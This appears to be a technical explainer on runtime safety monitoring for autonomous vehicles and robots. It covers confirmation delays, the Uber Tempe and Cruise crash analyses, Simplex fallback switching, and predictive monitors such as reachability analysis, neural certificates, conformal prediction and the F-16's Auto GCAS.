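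The usual remedy for false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given checks are all wrong is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, which means about one false alarm in 32 years of continuous driving. The four extra checks take 0.4 seconds. At 20 metres per second the car travels 8 metres in that time, so the trigger distance must increase from 33 metres to 41. If the designers add the confirmation but leave the trigger at 33 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 9.8 metres per second.

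The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses a real obstacle, because each miss restarts the count. If the monitor has a 90% chance of recognising the obstacle at each check, it needs an average of 6.9 checks to recognise it five times in a row. The delay also no longer has an upper limit, because the count could restart any number of times.

Errors are rarely independent. A monitor that mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid object will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later, because the steam is still there. Suppose 1% of checks are still wrong, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The errors then come in about 36 bursts an hour, each lasting ten checks on average. Two-thirds of the bursts last for at least five checks, so the monitor raises about 24 false alarms an hour instead of one in 32 years. Reducing that to one an hour would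 require 35 positive checks in a row, which adds 3.4 seconds, during which the car travels 68 metres.

A graduated response can reduce the distance that confirmation adds. The braking system that Gautham and colleagues simulated first warns the driver, then applies two levels of partial braking, and brakes fully only if the gap keeps closing. Similarly, the example car could brake at half strength during the 0.4 seconds it takes to confirm an alarm. Confirmation would then add about 4 metres to the distance it needs instead of 8. A false alarm would cause only brief, partial braking, but 360 false alarms an hour would still be too many.

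### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The speeds are close to those of the example car.

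| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s (44 mph) | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | The label changes to unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 | 20.0 m/s | The label changes back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | The label changes to bicycle |
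| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | The label changes to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s (43 mph) | The label changes to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | The suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
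| 0.02 | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) | The operator starts to steer |

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone about six seconds before the impact, looked up again about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed slightly before the alert because of a planned right turn, not in reaction to Herzberg.

Early accounts differ from this timeline in some details. Fortune (2018) used figures from the NTSB's preliminary report, which put the first detection at about six seconds before impact and the recognition that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, also published before the final report, described the car as alerting the operator while it suppressed the braking. According to the final report, the car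 gave no alert when the suppression began.

### Where the 5.6 seconds went

The FTTI applies to this crash only loosely. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guide to ISO 26262, restricts the standard to hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. Its inability to account for a pedestrian there could be called a design fault, but that fault existed long before Herzberg stepped into the road, so it makes more sense to measure the time from the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact.

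The system took 4.4 of those seconds to recognise the danger. The sensors had detected Herzberg, but the software kept reaching the wrong conclusion, so a faster processor would not have helped. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever the object's label changed. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she had been crossing the road the whole time. A confirmation counter that returns to zero after every disagreement has a similar effect.

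Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018 that kept the earlier positions and allowed for jaywalking. The simulated car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the crash. This suggests that most of the lost time was avoidable, although Uber was testing its own software on a case it already knew.

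The suppression took another second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over. The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be technically reasonable, because developers expect errors in an experimental system.

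Uber's software paused for a second only in emergencies, when there was least time to spare. It defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle were slightly closer than that, the software would declare an emergency and wait a second, leaving only about 22 metres. It could then no longer stop the car in time, unless the obstacle moved or turned out not to exist.

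The software was then designed not to brake as hard as it could. If its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The NTSB concluded that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. If the car had started braking immediately but kept to its limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. These rough estimates ignore the extra time she would have had to move out of the way.

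That extra time could have changed the outcome. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British testing body Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

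The operator was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to react usefully.

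After the crash, Uber removed the suppression in stages, let braking force build up four times as fast and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so this result doesn't show that the car could have operated without the suppression at 45 miles per hour.

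## What the system can safely do after an alarm

An early alarm helps only if the machine still has a safe action to take. The corridor robot nearly always has one, because it can brake and stand still for hours. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and if a car stops on a motorway, the car behind may hit it.

### Safe states

Engineers who work with ISO 26262 call the goal of an intervention a safe state, meaning a way of operating without unreasonable risk after a failure. The usual term for automated cars is minimal risk condition. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term implies less safety than "safe state" does, since a car that has stopped in the right-hand lane of a tunnel may be in a minimal risk condition and still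 be in some danger.

Hobbs and colleagues give a mathematical version, the backup set. It contains states in which a controller can keep the machine within its rules forever. With F as the set of forbidden states and B as the backup set, a state x is recoverable if the fallback controller reaches B within some time T without entering F on the way:

x(t) is outside F for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x(T) is in B.

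Designers then have to check only T seconds of motion instead of all future motion. For the corridor robot, B contains every state in which it stands still at least half a metre from the stairs. Braking from 1 metre per second takes half a second, so T is 0.5. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a tiny disturbance can push a machine out of such a set. For instance, a robot stopped on a ramp stays in B only if its brakes hold.

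In fast traffic, the safest way for a car to stop depends on the vehicle behind it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), another follows at the same speed, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the first car brakes fully, the second needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, a gap of 9 metres is enough because the second driver can brake harder. But the first car's stopping distance then doubles from 56 metres to 112, which may be more than the distance to the obstacle that set off the alarm.

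A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup set can consist of circles that it flies repeatedly. At 50 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 880 metres across. The aircraft can't fly that circle in a valley 600 metres wide, and in open air it can keep circling only until its fuel runs out.

Even a well-tested manoeuvre can be wrong in some states. Under the requirements Hobbs and colleagues list for the F-16's Auto GCAS, the system must not roll and pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the nose is too steep relative to the airflow. It must also stay off if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty inertial navigation system, for example, might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

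A machine with more manoeuvres available can recover from more states, so the alarm can come later. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres. One popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre is left, then carry it out.

### How a Simplex system switches

The decision module in a Simplex architecture has to switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in the recoverable set. At 1 metre per second the corridor robot needs 0.25 metres to stop, so under the half-metre rule it is recoverable until it is 0.75 metres from the stairs.

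Every twentieth of a second, the decision module takes the command that the primary controller proposes and calculates where the robot would be one control period later. When the robot is 0.84 metres from the stairs, driving on would bring it to 0.79, which is inside the recoverable set, so the module lets the command through. At the next reading, driving on would bring the robot from 0.79 metres to 0.74, which is outside the set, so the module switches to the fallback controller immediately and the robot stops at 0.54. If the module checked only the current state, it would switch at 0.74 metres, and the robot would break the rule by stopping at 0.49.

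The decision module also needs a rule for switching back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, combine both rules in one condition. The primary controller has control if

x′ is in R and t ≥ t_s + T_d,

and otherwise the fallback controller does. Here x′ is the predicted state, R is the recoverable set, t is the current time, t_s is the time of the last switch to the fallback controller and T_d is the minimum dwell time.

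Without a dwell time, control can switch rapidly between the primary and fallback controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a robot's primary controller keeps steering towards the kerb. When the robot reaches the boundary, the fallback controller steers it back inside, the decision module returns control, and the primary controller steers for the kerb again. This could happen several times a second. According to Hobbs and colleagues, chattering can wear out motors and brakes, interrupt other components and give passengers an unpleasant ride. It can also make the machine unstable, even if each controller would be stable alone.

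A dwell time gives the fallback controller long enough to settle the machine, but it does not repair the primary controller, so the same fault can return as soon as the wait ends. Some systems therefore need a person to reset them before the primary controller resumes. Auto GCAS gives control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### The price of a cautious boundary

Designers rarely know the recoverable set exactly, so they tend to use an estimate that is too small. The fallback controller then sometimes takes over when nothing is wrong, and the machine loses the performance its owners wanted from the primary controller.

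In a 1995 study, the designers of Auto GCAS had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Jäger and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a sidewalk 2 metres wide. The primary controller was a neural network. The fallback controller steered for a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second. To find the recoverable set, they simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 5 centimetres in one control period,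 so they replaced the prediction step with a boundary 5 centimetres further in, at 0.631 metres. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations.

They then ran each controller 30 times on a track with right-angled corners. One of the two neural networks was deliberately undertrained.

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
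| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fallback controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

On this track, Simplex kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, but the fallback controller alone was just as fast as the trained network with Simplex and stayed closer to the path. The long dwell time partly explains why using the network brought no gain in speed. In 12.45 seconds at half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres, which is most of the length of a shorter side of the track, so after a switch at one corner it was still in slow mode near the next. On a gently curving track, the trained network with Simplex was about 9% faster than the fallback controller.

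The 0.94-metre deviation is also well above the 0.681 metres that the analysis predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that their simulated paths did not cover. The robot stayed within the limit only because the limit left a margin above the predicted deviation.

### Several fallback controllers

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes the group made a year later to recover some of the lost performance. First, the recoverable set now depends on how sharply the path ahead curves, so a bend elsewhere no longer restricts the robot on a straight. Second, the robot has two fallback controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster, and it may switch from the first to the second during a recovery. Third, the primary controller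 regains control when the robot enters a small region around the path where the researchers have proved that the fallback controller is stable, not after a fixed dwell time.

They added hysteresis to prevent chattering at the edge of that region, so the robot has to go some way inside it before control returns. The hysteresis made no systematic difference in their tests.

An idealised simulation reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds, with 1,000 runs of each set-up. Predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of the path in every run. With both fallback controllers available, a recovery took 2.5 seconds on average and 4.4 at most. Under the primary controller, the robot could stray an average of 0.44 metres before the switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one fallback controller was available, so adding the second brought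 only a small gain.

The guarantee did not carry over to a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, or to the physical robot. These are the largest deviations across all set-ups on circular paths, with faults injected as before:

| Control periods predicted | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
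| 15 (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The model behind the proof leaves out wheel slip and the motors' response time. Looking further ahead compensates for this by making the robot switch earlier, but the researchers found the right horizon by trial. The evidence for safety on the physical robot is therefore a set of tests rather than a proof. Adding the second fallback controller also made the physical robot's results slightly worse. With a horizon of ten periods, each fallback controller alone kept the robot within 0.94 metres. With both available, the robot broke the limit three times, when it went straight to the faster controller.

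The last test, on an urban track, used a prediction of 12 periods and a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the fallback controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second. It intervened much less than in the 2025 design, but three runs on one track with a different robot are not enough to show how much less.

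### Responses milder than a full stop

Another way to make interventions less disruptive is to use different levels of response. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design for cars in which a simple, verified laser-ranging detector looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. When it finds one, the car brakes to a full stop. The detector doesn't take lanes into account, so the car also stops for harmless objects beside the road.

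The new design lets the verified part use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. In a driving simulator, the researchers hid a stationary obstacle from the neural network and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed every time under the network alone and stopped every time under both protected designs. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished the route in one run out of ten under the older design and seven out of ten under the new one.

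Another version reports the missed obstacle to the planning software and requests a new route before resorting to braking. In a separate simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The approach worked only when the planner began to change lanes early enough.

Safety designers normally keep unverified outputs out of the verified part. Bansal and colleagues prove that making an exception for the lane estimate is harmless as long as the estimate is right. If it is wrong, the car may coast towards an obstacle in its own lane instead of braking. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes an accident, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the verified part. When both the lane estimate and the obstacle detection fail, the risk of an accident in their model is f₁ for the older design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the new one. With f₁ = 0.2,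 f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk is 20% for the older design, 56% for the new one and 92% with no protection. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but that depends on the two errors rarely occurring together, and glare or heavy rain could cause both. Their guarantees also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles.

### The driver as fallback

Many systems hand control to a person instead of a fallback controller. UN Regulation 157 governs one such system, automated lane keeping, in which the driver may do other things while the car drives itself. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The first version covered driving in one lane at up to 60 km/h. A later version allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

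When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. Any film or game on the car's own screens has to stop at that moment, according to the summary reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service. If the driver does not respond, the car has to stop by itself. The regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to do so, except after a severe failure. While stopping, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

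At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while it brakes, so it must drive itself safely for more than half a kilometre after the demand. The driver can therefore serve as a fallback for a motorway exit or a worn lane marking that the car detects well in advance, but not for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. This is why the regulation requires the system to manage all situations itself, including failures.

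Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but many of those studies involved emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Under Regulation 157, the car would already have stopped before the slowest of them took over. These figures also measure only when drivers take the controls, and a driver who has just looked up from a phone may take hold of the wheel before understanding the surrounding traffic.

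Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027 and that they do not cover assisted systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, regulators were still amending the fallback requirements of the new UN regulation, number 185, shortly before the vote.

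### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had lost track of the woman's position and classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. One of its side cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them as part of a person.

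Pulling over is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre after a minor scrape, since a stationary car blocks traffic and other drivers may hit it. But this car had already stopped with a person underneath it, so pulling over was dangerous and staying still would have been safer.

Whether the car should stay or move depends on how sure the software is of its diagnosis. Suppose a car stopped in its lane causes a serious collision once in 1,000 cases, and moving off causes equally serious harm to anyone trapped underneath. Even if pulling over removed the collision risk completely, it would be better only if the chance of someone being trapped were below 1 in 1,000. The chance is far higher after the car has hit a pedestrian and the software has lost track of their position.

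In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision. Remaining stopped is a better default when the car cannot identify what it has hit, though a car stopped on a railway crossing would still have to move.

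## Monitors that predict violations

The example car can follow the rule d ≥ 2 + v²/16 because braking in a straight line has a simple formula. No such formula covers a jet pulling out of a dive over mountains, so its monitor has to predict the jet's path during flight. The length of time that a monitor's prediction covers is called its prediction horizon.

Predictive monitors use three main methods, which differ in what triggers an alarm.

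| Method | The monitor raises an alarm when |
|---|---|
| Logical prediction | every future that the model allows breaks the rule |
| Reachability analysis | at least one state that the machine could reach within the horizon breaks the rule |
| Statistical forecasting | the forecast breaks the rule after an allowance for its usual error |

Suppose the corridor robot is 2 metres from the stairs and driving towards them at 1 metre per second, and the monitor predicts two seconds ahead. Logical prediction raises no alarm, because the robot could still turn. Reachability analysis raises one, because the robot could cross the half-metre line in 1.5 seconds. A statistical forecast depends on what the robot has usually done at that spot, so it raises no alarm if the robot nearly always turns into the last office before the stairs.

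### Checking every future the model allows

The definition of a bad prefix covers even physically impossible continuations, which logical prediction leaves out. For a trace σ, a model M and a property φ, the verdict is

- true, if every continuation of σ that M allows satisfies φ;
- false, if every continuation of σ that M allows violates φ;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this definition to a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover drives between waypoints and measures radiation. It may carry on after a green reading, but after an orange or red one it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The researchers already had a design model of this behaviour in Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation that describes which events may follow which.

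The monitor first compares each event with the model. If the rover does something the model forbids, such as driving on to another waypoint after a red reading, the monitor rejects the trace immediately. If the event fits, the monitor works out which outcomes are still possible by combining the model with two automata, which are state diagrams that accept certain sequences of events. One accepts the runs that satisfy the property, and the other accepts those that violate it. After each event, the monitor checks whether each combination still has a way to continue. If only violating runs remain, the verdict is "false", and if only satisfying runs remain, it is "true".

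The table compares the event at which the monitor issued its verdict with the event at which the outcome would have been clear without prediction.

| Mission | Property | Verdict | Predicted at event | Plain at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The mission is completed | true | 25 | 25 |
| Normal | The rover visits every waypoint | true | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading, then abort | The mission is completed | false | 9 | 11 |
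| Red reading, then abort | A dangerous reading leads to an abort | true | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading, then abort | The mission is completed | false | 13 | 15 |
| Red reading, but the rover carries on | The mission is completed | false | 10 | 10 |

After a dangerous radiation reading, the monitor reported two events before the abort that the mission would fail. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that an operator could use this warning to replan. They measured the warning in events rather than time, so it could last as long as a drive back to the entrance or as little as the millisecond between two messages. The abort is also the rover's safe response to radiation, so the experiment shows that a model can help a monitor reach a verdict earlier, but not that the earlier verdict prevents an accident.

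In the last row, the rover made a move that the model doesn't allow, and the monitor rejected it only when it happened, as a reactive monitor would. Ferrando and colleagues say that the assumptions behind the prediction no longer apply once a trace departs from the model, and they don't claim to anticipate physical or sensor failures that the model leaves out.

A separate test on artificial models varied how early the outcome was settled. Each run contained a commitment event, after which only one outcome was possible, then a forced sequence of 1, 5, 10 or 20 events, and then a final event that made the outcome plain. The monitor always gave its verdict at the commitment event and no sooner, which was 2, 6, 11 or 21 events before the final event. The amount of notice therefore depended entirely on how long before the final event the outcome was fixed.

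If the model includes the fallback manoeuvres, a verdict of "false" comes too late to prevent an accident. To get a useful alarm, designers have to model the machine under its primary controller alone, so that "false" means the machine will break the rule unless the fallback controller takes over. But any software update can make this model out of date, so designers lose one of the main advantages of the Simplex architecture.

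Computation is the other cost. Ferrando and colleagues ran their artificial models on a desktop processor, an Intel Core i9.

| States in the model | One-off preparation | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.3 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 7.9 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 66 ms |
| 200 | about 390 s | about 700 ms |

Doubling the model from 100 states to 200 made each check about eleven times slower. The corridor robot has 50 milliseconds per control cycle, so even the 100-state model would be too slow if every cycle produced an event. In 700 milliseconds the example car travels 14 metres. Prediction took nearly all of the checking time, since comparing an event with the model took less than a millisecond at every size. The rover's own model was much faster to check, averaging 1.84 milliseconds per event. The artificial models were densely connected, which makes them a hard case. Ferrando and colleagues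 attribute the slowdown to the current prototype and suggest replacing its prediction component with a faster one.

### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state that the machine could enter within a horizon of h seconds, starting from state x, under any commands and disturbances the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm if this set overlaps the forbidden states F.

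Computers can rarely calculate the reachable set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap F, the machine is safe until the horizon, as long as the model is right. If it does overlap F, the machine may be in danger, or the overlap may contain only added states that the machine could never reach.

Even an exact set can cause many needless alarms. Suppose someone standing on the pavement beside the example car's lane could run into the road, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. After t seconds they could have covered ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so a monitor with a one-second horizon reacts only to people within 1 metre of the car's path. But the car needs 2.8 seconds to detect a danger and stop from 20 metres per second. Over that horizon the monitor has to react to anyone within 7.8 metres, so the car would hardly move on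 a city street.

Designers can shrink the set of predicted positions by assuming that people on the pavement stay there unless they are near a crossing. This removes most of the alarms, but the guarantee no longer covers anyone who steps out elsewhere. Uber's developers built a similar assumption into the software of the car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe.

### Checking a neural certificate while the system runs

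Reachability becomes more useful in combination with a certificate, a function that proves a controller safe. For the example car, the function B = d − 2 − v²/16 would do. It is zero or more exactly when the car can still keep the 2-metre rule, and it stays constant while the car brakes fully. More generally, a control barrier function B has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
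2. B(x) < 0 in every forbidden state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B is at least −α(B(x)), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall while it is large but not when it reaches zero, so the machine can't pass from a starting state to a forbidden one.

For complicated machines, engineers train a neural network to act as B. The network may be wrong somewhere, and checking it everywhere before deployment takes a lot of computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) illustrate this with a grid of test points in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. If a check needs 100 points in each dimension, a system with six dimensions needs 100⁶ points, or a trillion, whereas a check along a single path through the same space needs only about 100. They therefore check the certificate at runtime, and only in the region the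 machine could soon enter.

The monitor requires only the limits on the controller's commands, not a description of how the controller works. It uses those limits to compute the reachable region one time step at a time. If the region stays clear of the forbidden states, the monitor takes no further action. If the two overlap, the monitor searches between the current state and a forbidden one for a point where B is zero, and tests whether the certificate's conditions hold around that point.

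The structure of the network makes this test fast. Each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input. Within any region where the pattern of active neurons stays the same, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the conditions become simple inequalities. The monitor checks one such region, then the neighbouring regions where a single neuron differs, and so on outwards. If any region fails, the monitor issues a warning and the fallback controller can take over. A reachable set that touches F doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, because a sound certificate can rule out the danger.

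Let ε be the interval between observations and h the time that must remain safe after each verdict, for example to let a vehicle stop. The monitor has to look ahead 2ε + h, because one interval may pass while the check runs and another before the next verdict is ready. In the example car, ε is 0.1 seconds and the intervention takes 2.64 seconds, so the monitor would have to look 2.84 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that this is enough if every check finishes within ε.

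The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another one in orbit while staying inside a permitted zone. The controller chose a new thrust every 0.1 seconds, and the monitor looked up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds. A conventional tool that checks the whole state space needed 50 seconds and 253 seconds to approve the two smallest networks, and had no result for a larger one after two hours. The tool found an error in the largest network, which had 16 layers, in 6 seconds.

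The monitor gave no warnings for the two approved networks. For the faulty 16-layer network, the number of simulated runs with a warning rose steeply with the horizon:

| Horizon | Runs with a warning, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 |
| 8 s | 31 |
| 12 s | 68 |
| 16 s | 124 |
| 20 s | 181 |

Henzinger and colleagues take the rise as evidence that looking further ahead exposes more errors in the certificate. But a warning means only that the certificate fails somewhere in the region the satellite could enter. The satellite may never go there, and it may be safe even if it does. They point out that a faulty certificate can be good enough in the part of the space a run visits. They don't report how many of the 181 runs would have ended badly, so we can't tell from the table which warnings were early detections and which were false alarms.

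The proof requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds, and an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish that. A late verdict does the most harm when the system is near the edge of its certified region. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer there, because more small regions need testing.

### Forecasts with an error bound

Statistical forecasting replaces the full set of possible futures with a single prediction and a margin of error. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing that margin from past errors. It works with any forecaster, including a neural network whose inner workings are unknown.

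Suppose a program forecasts how far the corridor robot will be from the stairs in half a second. The designers record 99 calibration runs that were not used to build the program. For each run, they note the largest amount by which the forecast overstated the true distance. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors, say 8 centimetres. On a new run, the monitor raises an alarm when the forecast falls below 0.58 metres, the half-metre limit plus 8 centimetres.

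The chance that a new run has an error above 8 centimetres is at most 5%. The argument needs only that the 99 old runs and the new one are exchangeable, which means that they would be equally likely to occur in any order. The new run's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth, and in 95 of those 100 positions it is no larger than the chosen margin. In general, with n calibration runs and an accepted error rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

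k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The method needs an enormous amount of data to achieve very small error rates. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th error to pick, so n has to be at least 1/α − 1. An error rate of one in a thousand requires 999 calibration runs. The 10⁻⁹ rate that commercial aviation uses would require almost a billion, which is the same problem that made testing impractical.

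The 5% is also an average over all runs. If the robot passes a glass wall in 4% of its runs and the forecast is wrong every time it does, the guarantee can still hold, even though it provides no useful assurance near the glass.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, and cleaners polish the floor, which doubles the errors. An 8-centimetre margin that used to fail in one run in 20 now fails in about one in five, and the calculation does not reveal the change. An update to the robot's navigation software could have the same effect if the new version takes corners differently, so the designers would have to collect new calibration runs after each update. The satellite monitor avoids this problem because it relies on the limits of the thrusters, not on how the controller usually behaves.

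### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, avoids much of this difficulty because it predicts only the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, not what the pilot will do or everywhere the jet could go.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map stored on board. To recover, it pulls the jet up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). It runs in the background without any pilot action, but the pilot can override it.

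Hobbs and colleagues call simulating the recovery an implicit method, because it never calculates the set of safe states. Explicit methods calculate that set before the machine runs, which leaves little to compute later but may be impossible for a complicated machine. A simulated recovery is usually quick to compute, and if the surroundings or the machine change, engineers only have to update the simulation. One weakness is that the simulation produces only separate points along the path. At 200 metres per second, points computed every tenth of a second are 20 metres apart, and a narrow ridge could lie between two of them. Engineers can solve this with a finer simulation or a larger buffer.

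A rough calculation shows why a jet's ground-collision alarm needs to predict the flight path instead of relying on a fixed minimum height. Suppose a jet flying at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) needs one second to roll level before a 5 g pull. Gravity cancels one of the five g, so the jet flies an arc with a radius of about 200²/(4 × 9.8), or 1,020 metres. From a 60-degree dive it loses about 680 metres, 170 during the roll and 510 during the pull. From a 10-degree dive it loses about 50 metres. An alarm set at 680 metres would sound constantly in low-level flight, and one set at 50 metres would sound too late to prevent a crash from the steeper dive.

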